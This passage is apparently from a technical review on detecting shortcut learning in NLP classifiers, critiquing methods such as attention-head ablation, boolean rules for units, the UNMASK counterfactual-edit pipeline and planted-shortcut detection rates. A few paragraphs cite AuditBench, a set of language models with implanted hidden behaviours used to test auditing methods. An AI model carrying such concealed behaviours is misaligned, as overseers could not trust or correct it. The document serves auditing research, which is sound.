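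In another experiment, they switched off the attention heads that contributed most to the shortcut. Misleading names then lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points, down from 30, while accuracy on reviews with the original actors hardly changed. The negative actor's name now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the positive actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11. A researcher who checked only the negative actor might have concluded that the shortcut was gone.

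According to the study, switching off a head can also make it look less important than it is, because later heads may compensate for it. So a small change in the output doesn't prove that the classifier normally makes little use of that head.

The rarer the planted name, the more components seemed to be involved. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that a network dedicates specific components to a shortcut only if it sees the shortcut often. That would make it harder to show that a classifier does not use a rare shortcut, because the cue would be both hard to find in the probing set and spread widely through the network. However, where the paper reports accuracy, the rarest names had little or no effect on it, so some of the apparent spread may be noise. Comparing names in 1% and 0.1% of the reviews is more informative, because the classifier used for that comparison still clearly relied on the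 name at 0.1%.

The study covers one kind of cue in one small model, and the researchers knew which names to follow. Their interventions traced most of this known shortcut, but even then left part of its effect unexplained.

### Rules from units to labels

Another approach uses rules to describe the whole step from hidden units to labels. Mu and Andreas had raised the idea of replacing a network with a simple classifier built from formulas. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, do something similar for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six layers and 66 million parameters. They test it on a classifier that labels tweets as anger, joy, optimism or sadness, with 80.59% accuracy on the test set.

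For each unit and emotion, the analysis uses the activation threshold that best separates tweets with that emotion from all others. Separation is measured by purity, which is the share of tweets with the emotion that activate the unit at or above the threshold plus the share of other tweets that activate it below the threshold. Purity ranges from 1 for a unit that doesn't separate the two groups to 2 for one that separates them perfectly. The average purity of the selected units rises from 1.1 in the first layer to 1.8 in the last.

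The 15 units with the highest purity for each emotion become yes-or-no features. Each tweet with the emotion has a pattern of these features, such as "units 1 and 2 are on, unit 3 is off". Joining all the patterns with OR gives a very long rule, which a decision tree learner shortens. The final rules for the last layer have between 20 and 38 alternatives per emotion, each with four to six conditions on average. They classify 80.58% of the tweets correctly, almost exactly the same share as the network.

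The rules and the network are equally accurate, but this does not mean that they make the same predictions. Both are wrong on about 19% of the tweets, and if they were wrong on different ones, they would disagree on almost 39%. Geng and colleagues report direct agreement only for four small benchmarks without text, where it was between 90% and 93%. Agreement on the tweets is probably high, but showing that the network does not use a cue requires agreement on the inputs that contain it, which may be few.

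The selection also leaves out most of the units that could carry a cue. It keeps at most 60 units for the four emotions, so the rules miss any effect spread thinly over the rest of the layer. The thresholds also hide changes in activation strength, as they do in Mu and Andreas's method.

Geng and colleagues found that the shortened rules rarely require a unit to be off, and conclude that the units work mainly as filters for particular inputs. But purity favors units that are more active for the given emotion, so the method is unlikely to select a unit that affects the prediction by being off.

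The researchers connect the units to words by masking a word in a tweet and checking whether one of the rule's alternatives changes from true to false. They also record the word's position, for example at the end of the tweet or after the verb. In the first two layers, the top rule for sadness depends mostly on common words such as "the" and "of". In the last layer, it depends on words such as "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

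Masking changes the input, so it provides better evidence than observing which words tend to occur when a unit is active. But if a tweet contains both "sad" and "depression" and either is enough, masking one of them changes nothing. The test also starts from rules that are already true, so it cannot reveal a word that keeps a rule from becoming true.

The resulting word list identified sad tweets with an F1 of 0.499, which is clearly better than the 0.297 of an existing dictionary of emotional words but still far from accurate. The rules describe how units lead to labels much better than the words describe what activates the units, and a claim about a word depends on both steps. For example, "never" is among the ten most important words for sadness, although it is hardly a sad word. The classifier could be using it as a shortcut or responding sensibly to phrases such as "never again", and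 we can't tell which from the rule or the word list.

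## Testing a cue by editing the input

A boolean rule can also describe the input alone, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word". A researcher can use counterfactual edits to remove the cue from sentence pairs that match the rule, then compare the classifier's output before and after. This comparison covers every path from the words to the prediction, so it doesn't depend on how well a formula fits a hidden unit or how many units share the cue. The choice of rules, the number of pairs and the quality of the rewriting still matter.

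### From candidate rules to edited sentences

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK pipeline automates these steps. For NLI, it starts from 5,000 MNLI training pairs, balanced across the three labels.

1. GPT-4o reads the pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and writes up to five surface patterns per batch. Each pattern comes with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description.
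2. A program runs every rule on the 5,000 pairs. It keeps a rule only if its association with a label is significant in 70% of the data and again in the other 30%, with odds at least 1.5 times as high when the rule is true. GPT-4o's 625 raw candidates shrink to 172 distinct ones, and the ten with the best scores go on.
3. A screen looks at pairs where the cue points to the wrong label, such as a hypothesis with "never" that does not contradict its premise. If the classifier predicts contradiction more often on these pairs than on pairs without the cue, the rule passes.
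4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs that contain the cue, with instructions to keep the true label. Running the code shows whether the cue is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without knowing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

For each accepted edit, the researchers calculate the shift in the probability of the label that the cue favours:

shift = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

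They count a cue as used if removing it lowers the probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01. A cue whose removal raises the probability counts as unused, however large the effect. That makes sense when looking for a specific shortcut, but a claim that the classifier does not use a cue would have to cover changes in both directions.

### Ten cues on MNLI

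BERT met the criterion for nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa for six. Each model's verdicts were the same in all three of its training runs. The shifts below appear to be BERT's, averaged over its three runs. The p-values come from one run of each model.

| Rule | Label | Pairs | Shift (points) | p, BERT | p, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 106 | −15.0 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
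| Shared words exceed 50% of the shorter sentence | entailment | 188 | −13.2 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 141 | −11.4 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 93 | −11.1 | <0.001 | 0.003 |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 152 | −8.6 | <0.001 | 0.008 |
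| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | 0.003 | 0.911 |
| "and", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 75 | −6.7 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 47 | −10.1 | 0.007 | 0.173 |
| "always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | 0.113 | 0.140 |

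The pipeline found the overlap and negation cues without anyone naming them in advance. It also found a length cue that Mu and Andreas's word features could not express. The low accuracy of both models on parts of HANS supports the conclusion about overlap.

The negative results are harder to interpret. All ten cues had passed the screen for both models, so RoBERTa predicted contradiction too often even on pairs with the four cues it supposedly does not use. The researchers don't accept the screen as proof that a model uses a cue, because such pairs may simply be harder to classify. But the only evidence that RoBERTa does not use these four cues is the result of the edits.

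### A null result with a shift of 7.4 points

The last cue in the table, with an odds ratio of 10.01, is a poor example of a strong correlation that neither model relies on, though Ravuru and Srivastava use it as one.

Removing this cue lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the cues that passed the test. The average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.32 for this cue, compared with 0.28 for negation words in the hypothesis, which passed easily. The main difference is the number of pairs, which was 421 for the negation cue and 27 for this one. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough for p < 0.01. Finding that many at the rate in the sample would have required about 13,000 MNLI pairs instead of 5,000.

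Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test had little power. It had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. They still consider the small effect and a confidence interval that includes zero "consistent with genuine non-exploitation". But the interval is equally consistent with a large effect. The 90% interval runs from about −15 to just above zero, so it includes nearly every shift in the table. Agreement between the three training runs adds little evidence, because they all use the same 27 pairs.

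The code makes the conclusion even less plausible. Every pair that matches this rule also has a negation word in the hypothesis, and according to the same study, both models rely on negation words. Unless the premise also contains a negative word, the pair matches the rule about absolute words too, which BERT uses. It would be strange for BERT to use the broader cue but not in most of its typical cases.

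### When a null result becomes a bound

"No significant effect" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the test was too weak to find it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing to tell these apart. The researcher first decides which effects would be too small to matter, for example shifts between −3 and +3 points. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out shifts of −3 or lower and shifts of +3 or higher. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the true average shift is probably within the range. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the range.

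Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, distinguishes four outcomes, because an effect can differ significantly from zero or not, and can be statistically equivalent to zero or not. The cue with 27 pairs is neither, so its result is undetermined. Lakens's formula also shows how much data a useful null result would need. If the true average shift is zero, the number of pairs for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence is about

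n = 8.6 / (bound / standard deviation)²

BERT's shifts for this cue have a standard deviation of about 23 points. With a bound of 3 points, n is roughly 520 pairs, almost twenty times as many as the test has.

RoBERTa's average shifts were smaller than 3 points for the three other cues on which it did not meet the criterion, but an average within the range is not enough to establish equivalence. The most convincing result is for "there", "was", "is" or "are" with "no" or "none". If RoBERTa's shifts vary about as much as BERT's, the 90% interval for this cue reaches roughly 4 points in either direction, which would nearly establish equivalence and would exclude a shift as large as BERT's. For the other two cues, the interval extends to about twice the measured shift, so it could reach −6 points or lower. The study goes too far in calling RoBERTa "immune" to them.

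Other researchers have started to report null results more carefully. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a test of whether language models give in to users, separates confirmed null results from unresolved ones. It confirms only one, where the measured effect was 0.7 points on 196 items and the data were enough to place the effect within a preset range of ±4.5 points. Another comparison remains unresolved because it has fewer items, so the data can only place the effect within ±15.2 points.

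If no range is an obvious choice, one can report the smallest range that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For BERT and the cue with 27 pairs, that range is about ±15 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that such a range shows only which effects the data exclude, not that the remaining effects are negligible.

Equivalence testing can also miss a shortcut that affects only a few inputs, because it tests the average shift. If removing a cue lowers the probability by 60 points in one of 78 pairs and changes nothing in the others, the average shift is only −0.8 points, even though the classifier clearly relied on the cue in that one pair.

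If editing the cue changes no prediction in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on the true rate of change is about 3/n, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 trials. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. The guide also advises checking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. For edited sentences, the equivalent check is whether the edits would have revealed the shortcut if the classifier used it.

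Ravuru and Srivastava report average probabilities, not the number of changed labels. But even if no label had changed, the true rate of label changes could be as high as 3.8% for the cue with 78 pairs and 6.4% for the cue with 47. For the cue with 27 pairs, the exact limit is 10.5%. These limits apply to pairs that contain the cue and that GPT-4o managed to edit. If the classifier relies on the cue mainly in pairs that are hard to edit, the rate across all pairs with the cue could be higher.

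The trials also have to be independent. *UNMASK* has 55 accepted edits from the 27 pairs and correctly counts each original only once. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar problem with 195 test items from only 75 prompts. Counting by prompt increases the smallest detectable effect, and the claimed bound no longer clearly holds.

### Sentiment words

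Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The pipeline selected ten cues for each, nearly all lists of sentiment words. One IMDB rule is true if the review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", and another is true if it contains "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible". Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test. None met the criterion, and the average shifts were only −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 points on IMDB.

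The study calls this result correct because the task is about sentiment words. But a good classifier should then respond to those words. It would be odd for BERT to reach 92% accuracy on IMDB while ignoring words like "terrible".

A better explanation is the constraint on the edits. Suppose a review consists of the sentence "The acting is terrible". To remove "terrible" and keep the review negative, the editor has to write something like "The acting is dreadful". A classifier that relies entirely on sentiment words will classify both versions as negative, so the shift will be close to zero. The result then shows that BERT doesn't depend on the particular word "terrible", but it doesn't show whether BERT depends on negative words in general.

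The NLI prompt forbids GPT-4o from replacing a cue with a synonym that is missing from the rule's list, and the sentiment prompt seems to be adapted from the same template. But this instruction is hard to follow when the label depends on the cue, and the study's own NLI example breaks it. In the original hypothesis, "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" this style. In the edited version, they "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The rule for negation words lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the code treats the negation as removed. A classifier that relies on negation could easily treat both versions the same.

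An automatic check could catch many of these substitutions. The editing procedure in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) rejects rewrites that introduce a banned substitute title and lets the editor declare an edit impossible. For film reviews, a check against a large sentiment dictionary could do the same. It would probably reject most edits of short reviews, which would at least show that we can't answer the question with this test.

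In long reviews, the editor may be able to delete the word without replacing it. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens (words or word pieces), compared with 19 for SST-2 sentences. However, a long review usually has other sentiment words that support the same label. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, found that the measured effect of a word shrinks considerably when a sentence contains several words that affect the label.

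Changes in probability can also be small when the classifier is very confident, even if a word has a strong effect. Suppose a word multiplies the odds of "negative" by 7.4, adding 2 to the log-odds. Removing it from a review with a 99.9% probability of being negative would lower that probability to 99.3%, a shift of only 0.6 points. Adding it to a review with a 27% probability would raise that probability to 73%. An average shift of 0.67 points on IMDB is therefore compatible with a strong effect on the odds. Reporting the change in log-odds would avoid this problem, as would adding cues to uncertain examples as well as removing them from confident ones.

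Another experiment in the study suggests that BERT does use information related to these words. The researchers applied LEACE, a method that removes chosen features from a network's internal representation, to the eight cues, and accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. They note that this is a coarser intervention than removing a word, since it destroys much of what the network represents about sentiment. Still, the result is consistent with a classifier that relies on sentiment vocabulary and can use one negative word in place of another.

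The sentiment tests used one model and one training run. The study does not report the number of pairs or a confidence interval for each cue, so readers cannot run an equivalence test or apply the rule of three using the published results. These results support at most the claim that replacing or deleting the listed words, while keeping the sentiment, changed BERT's average probability very little.

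### Cues that are part of the meaning

The problem with sentiment words is an extreme case of a general one. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues that are necessary but not sufficient for it. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, so a good classifier should ignore it. Negation is often necessary, so a classifier that ignored it would do worse at the task. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise that says the differential adds up over time, but it would not contradict the premise without "not".

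An irrelevant cue is straightforward to edit. *Informativeness and Invariance*, a paper from the same year, gives the example that a review's sentiment should not depend on who the actors are. The actor names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted are therefore convenient to test, because swapping one for another does not change the review's correct label.

Removing a necessary cue can show only that the classifier responds to it, as it should. Testing whether the cue alone is enough to trigger a label requires examples that contain the cue but have different labels, as HANS does for overlap. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, compared with 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs with high overlap in MNLI. However, HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a failure there may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

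Ravuru and Srivastava try to avoid the problem by expressing the same relation with different words. This is possible more often for NLI than for sentiment, but it can require a lot of rewriting. To get below three shared words, for example, the editor has to remove even repeated words such as "the" and "is". Lower classifier confidence may be justified when the paraphrase is less obvious, and this could account for part of the 15-point shift.

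### What else an edit changes

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 edits that the pipeline had accepted, five for each cue on MNLI and on CivilComments, a dataset of reader comments labelled for toxicity. The edits kept the true label in 94 cases and removed the cue in 98. Five of the six label errors were among the 50 MNLI edits. The researchers describe these five as borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely", and all five would be acceptable under a more lenient standard.

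Even a 10% error rate can matter for shifts of this size. If one in ten contradictions became neutral, and a sound classifier lowered its probability of contradiction by 70 points in those cases, the average shift would be −7 points, about as large as several of the confirmed effects. The errors were subtle, so their real contribution is probably smaller, but they make the weaker positive results less certain.

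The audit provides less support for the null results. Five edits per cue are too few to judge any single cue, because the error rate could be as high as 45% even if all five were correct. The audit also included no sentiment edits, which are the most likely to have replaced a cue with an equivalent.

Language models also make changes that nobody asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reward models, which score a language model's answers, and reports that GPT-4o almost always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. If a classifier reacts to the cleaner text, the shift in its output combines this reaction with the effect of the cue. The two can add up to a false positive or cancel out and produce a false null.

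Their solution is to rewrite twice. For *UNMASK*, this would mean removing the cue from a pair, asking the model to put it back, and comparing the two rewritten versions. Both would then have corrected typos. The method gives the right average if the unwanted changes are the same whether the model is removing the cue or restoring it, and if their effect adds to that of the cue. It would not help with sentiment words, because removing the cue replaces "terrible" with "dreadful", and putting "terrible" back undoes that change.

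Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold everything else fixed. When several cues occur in one pair, GPT-4o also tries to remove them together. They therefore treat the measured shift as an upper limit on each cue's contribution. The shift is an upper limit only if all the changes move the probability in the same direction. If removing a cue lowers the probability by 5 points and an unintended change raises it by 5, the measured shift is zero.

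The joint edits can also make a cue look more important than it is. On CivilComments, all ten cues met the criterion for both models when GPT-4o removed them together. When GPT-4o removed one cue at a time, interjections no longer met the criterion for BERT (p = 0.068). As with the NLI cues, this p-value alone doesn't show that BERT ignores interjections.

### What the rules cannot express

A rule's code may not match its description. The study's "contradictory absolutes" cue is true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", even if the other has no absolute word. One IMDB rule is supposed to find "favorite" in a negative context, but it checks for the letters "no" anywhere in the review, so "know" or "another" is enough. Several rules are also case-sensitive, so a hypothesis that begins with "No" may not count as containing "no". Anyone who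 reports that a classifier does not use a cue should therefore publish the code as well as the description, as Ravuru and Srivastava do.

They also state that their method can't find shortcuts that depend on meaning, topic, style or the overall balance of labels, because no fixed rule over the text captures them. The search for rules is also incomplete. When the researchers repeated it with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, nine of GPT-4o's ten cues reappeared among the candidates. This overlap is reassuring for the cues on the list, but both models could miss the same other cues. The researchers tested only the ten best of the original search's 172 distinct rules on BERT and RoBERTa.

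Ravuru and Srivastava's results on RewardBench2, a benchmark that compares preferred and rejected answers from language models, show this limit most clearly. They ran the first two steps on it, and in the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate rules had a significant association with the preferred answer. They say they can't tell whether the answers contain no surface cues or only cues that their rules cannot express. A weak cue could also have missed the significance threshold. The experiment did not include a classifier or reward model, so even a complete list of cues in the data would not have shown what such a model relies on.

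## How often a search finds a shortcut that was planted

If a search finds no shortcut, either the classifier has none or the search missed it. The chance of a miss depends on the method's detection rate, which is the share of shortcut-using classifiers in which the method finds the shortcut. Researchers can measure this rate by planting known shortcuts in training data and running the method on the resulting classifiers.

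### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 300 of 1,000 classifiers have a shortcut, and a method detects it in 60% of those 300. It also falsely reports a shortcut in 10% of the other 700, or 70 classifiers. The method then finds no shortcut in 120 classifiers that have one and 630 that don't, so a classifier with a clean result still has a 120/750, or 16%, chance of having a shortcut. If the method detects 95% of the shortcuts, it misses only 15, and the chance falls to 15/645, or about 2%.

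In general, if p is the chance of a shortcut before the search, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of a shortcut after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, a clean result doesn't change the chance that the classifier uses a shortcut. Otherwise, the false-alarm rate matters less here than the detection rate. In the 60% example, eliminating all false alarms would lower the chance of a shortcut after a clean result only from 16% to 15%.

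The prior matters a lot. A prior of 0.3 may be reasonable for a cue picked from a long list, but Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of their ten cues for BERT on MNLI. With a prior of 0.9, if a method that detects 95% of shortcuts finds nothing, there is still a 33% chance that the classifier uses the shortcut.

The remaining risk also grows with the number of cues checked. Assuming the cues are independent, if a method with a 95% detection rate clears ten of them, each with a 0.3 prior probability of being used, the chance that the classifier relies on at least one is about 21%.

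### Checking that the classifier learned the cue

A classifier can ignore a cue planted in its training data. When it does, a method is correct not to report the cue, and counting this as a miss makes the detection rate look too low.

Some models with an implanted behavior don't show it reliably. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviors, for testing methods that look for them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a preregistered check of 13 of these models, which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model.

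Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used a stricter check for text classifiers. They planted made-up tokens in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on texts in which only these tokens determined the label. The classifiers labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50% right, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label.

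### Highlighted words

Bastings and colleagues used these classifiers to evaluate salience methods, which score each word of an input by its importance to the prediction. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one made-up token always means the first label, and another always means the second.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third made-up token also occurs in the text.
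- **Ordered pair:** both tokens occur, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The score is precision, the share of the method's top one or two words that are tokens from the shortcut. The results below are for IMDB reviews. The LSTM is a recurrent network, like the sentence reader in Mu and Andreas's classifier.

| Method | Classifier | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
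|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The gradient measures how much the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly. LIME masks random words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output.

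If the test had used only single-token shortcuts, all three methods would have looked perfect for the LSTM. When the shortcut used two tokens, each method missed a substantial share of it. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking its length lowered the precision for BERT on single-token shortcuts in SST-2 from 0.99 to about 0.4. A detection rate therefore applies to one version of a method, one type of classifier and one type of shortcut. These numbers come from a single training run of each classifier.

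The test uses only texts that contain the shortcut, so even perfect precision does not mean the search would always find the shortcut. If a cue occurs in 0.3% of texts and a person inspects 100 random ones, the chance of seeing the cue at least once is 26%.

### Eight planted phrases

*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) avoids this sampling problem by summarizing the whole training set. It extracts rules of the form "if the text contains this phrase, the classifier predicts this label". Unlike Mu and Andreas's formulas, which describe hidden units, these rules describe the classifier's predictions directly.

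The method first collects frequent phrases from the training data and keeps those that tend to occur with one predicted label. It then inserts each phrase into texts on which the classifier is undecided. If the average probability of the label exceeds 0.7, the phrase becomes a rule. One rule for a BERT classifier of film reviews is that "because he's" means a negative review.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues added eight phrases to the start of training texts, four for each label. Most of the phrases are meaningless, such as "acceptable retrieval conditional" or "ike hurricane october precipitation". They varied the share of texts with a phrase (20% or 80%) and how often a phrase appeared with its main label (60% or 90%). The table shows how many of the eight phrases the method found.

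| Dataset | 90% same label, in 80% of texts | 90% same label, in 20% of texts | 60% same label, in 80% of texts | 60% same label, in 20% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (film reviews) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (climate claims) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| All four | 29 of 32 | 22 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 4 of 32 |

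The 100% detection rate on MultiRC in the paper's abstract holds only for the easiest setting. Suppose the prior probability of a shortcut is 30% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut is 4% at the detection rate in the first column. At the rate in the last column it is 29%, so in the hardest setting a search that finds nothing is almost no evidence against a shortcut.

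Eight phrases are also too few to establish a high detection rate. A method that finds all eight could still have a true rate as low as 69%, the lower 95% confidence bound, since 0.69^8 is about 5%. Establishing a rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level would take 59 planted shortcuts with no misses, or 93 with one.

Some of the apparent misses at 60% may be correct, because a classifier gains little by using a phrase that predicts the label only slightly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues cite the agreement between their rules and word highlights as evidence that the classifiers learned the phrases. This evidence is weaker than the accuracy check that Bastings and colleagues used, and it doesn't show how many of the undetected phrases affected the predictions.

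The method also misses some shortcuts by design. In SST-2, it considers only phrases that occur at least 100 times, so it never detects rarer ones. It would also discard a phrase that raises the probability of a label from 50% to 65%, even though that effect is larger than most of those Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Zhang and colleagues count a planted phrase as found if it appears anywhere in the output. Without planted phrases, their method returned 154 rules for the Movies dataset, and someone would have to recognize which ones are shortcuts. When four machine learning developers judged the rules for an LSTM on SST-2, they agreed no more often than chance.

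*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with image classifiers that estimated age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the planted signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. In classifiers without a shortcut, adding the signal switched less than 10% of predictions.

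When the researchers knew the signal and looked at images that contained it, most methods could reveal the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. On images without the signal, the methods did not reliably distinguish the flawed classifiers from the normal ones.

The highlights also caused false alarms. For dog breeds, the researchers scored how closely the highlighted area matched the location of the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. The simple gradient scored 0.71 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that did not, so a highlighted tag was not evidence that the classifier relied on it.

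Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Participants who saw only predictions gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5, even when the researchers had warned them about possible spurious signals. Those who saw explanations but received no warning gave it a median of 3, which is still not a rejection. Only participants who received both a warning and explanations based on named concepts clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

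*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all. Still, a detection rate measured by researchers who know the planted cue probably overstates how often people who don't know it would find it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The more recent tests cover other kinds of data, and their detection rates are still modest. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that its method found 79% of planted shortcuts. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a search that found nothing would lower the probability of a shortcut from 30% to about 9%.

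In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each of five pairs, they trained one classifier on clips of the target sound that also contained the second sound, and another on clips of the target sound without it. Their method finds the parts of a clip that matter to the prediction, has six audio-language models describe them, and keeps the concepts that at least three of the models agree on.

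Four of the five classifiers learned the shortcut. The fifth, trained on barking dogs with a ticking clock, was about equally accurate with and without the clock. The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts and raised no false alarm about the second sound for the other classifiers. For birds with wind, it returned only "continuous sound", although removing the wind reduced the classifier's average recall by 18 percentage points. It did name laughter, where the reduction was only 8 points, so a stronger effect is not always easier to describe. Four shortcuts are a small sample, and the true detection rate could be anywhere between 19% and 99%.

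*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions to features inside a network, using 100 pairs of inputs that differed by a known edit. The score is the chance that a method ranks a feature affected by the edit above an unrelated one, so guessing yields 0.5. The best method scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.52 when it removed something. Testing insertions alone would have greatly overstated the method's usefulness.

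### A test for formulas

No published study appears to have planted a shortcut and measured how often boolean formulas for hidden units reveal it. Zhang and colleagues mention Mu and Andreas's method but did not test it on their own phrases. Later research on formulas and other unit explanations, including work by La Rosa and Gilpin and by Oikarinen and colleagues, has mainly measured how well the explanations fit the units.

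The closest test, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), used ordinary-language descriptions of the units in an image classifier that had learned to rely on text in the images. Switching off units whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter" raised accuracy on images with misleading text by 4.9 percentage points, much more than switching off arbitrary units, but did not completely remove the reliance. The descriptions helped locate a known shortcut, but measuring a detection rate would require many classifiers with different shortcuts.

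The experiment for formulas would not be difficult with a classifier as small as Mu and Andreas's:

1. Plant cues of different types in NLI training data, including single words, pairs of words and ordered pairs. Vary how common they are and how reliably they predict the label.
2. For each cue, train a second classifier on data that contains the same words equally often, but without any connection to the label.
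3. Add the cue to new sentence pairs and measure how much the predictions change, to establish which classifiers learned the shortcut and how strongly they rely on it.
4. Give all the classifiers to someone who does not know the cues. This person runs the formula search with a fixed word list, probing set and length limit, and reports suspected shortcuts by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Calculate the detection rate for the learned shortcuts and the false-alarm rate for the second group of classifiers.

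Step 4 needs a stricter rule than reporting every word in a formula, because about 77 units with five features each would yield up to 385 conditions, many of them on harmless words. The rule might require that the unit's output weights favor a label and that editing the word changes some predictions.

How often the planted cue occurs could largely determine whether the search finds it. Mu and Andreas's search requires a unit to fire on at least 500 pairs, so a unit that fires only for the cue can receive a formula only if the cue occurs in at least 5% of the probing set. Such a unit would receive one at the frequency in Bastings and colleagues' data, where each single-token cue occurred in about 8% of the training texts, but not at the 0.3% that Eshuijs and colleagues used for actor names. If the cue is two words in a particular order, the formulas could at best name the words, not their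 order.

### From planted cues to natural ones

Most planted cues are easier to find than natural ones. The phrases planted in *DISCO* were meaningless and always at the start of the text. A natural cue such as "nobody" occurs in far fewer texts, contributes to their meaning, and shares its effect with other negation words. A search that reliably finds one strong planted phrase may miss many small cues of this kind.

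In the actor-name study, a name in only 0.1% of the reviews lowered accuracy on misleading examples by 4 percentage points, even when a fifth of its occurrences had the opposite label. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search of a dataset for correlations that researchers had planted in 0.1% to 1% of its 10,000 texts. The share of relevant results increased with the number of planted texts. This search did not involve a classifier, but a formula search would probably have a similar problem with rare cues.

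How a network acquires a behavior can also affect how easy the behavior is to find. In *AuditBench*, behaviors learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than behaviors learned from demonstrations. A natural shortcut that a classifier picks up gradually from thousands of examples may be easier or harder to find than one that researchers insert.

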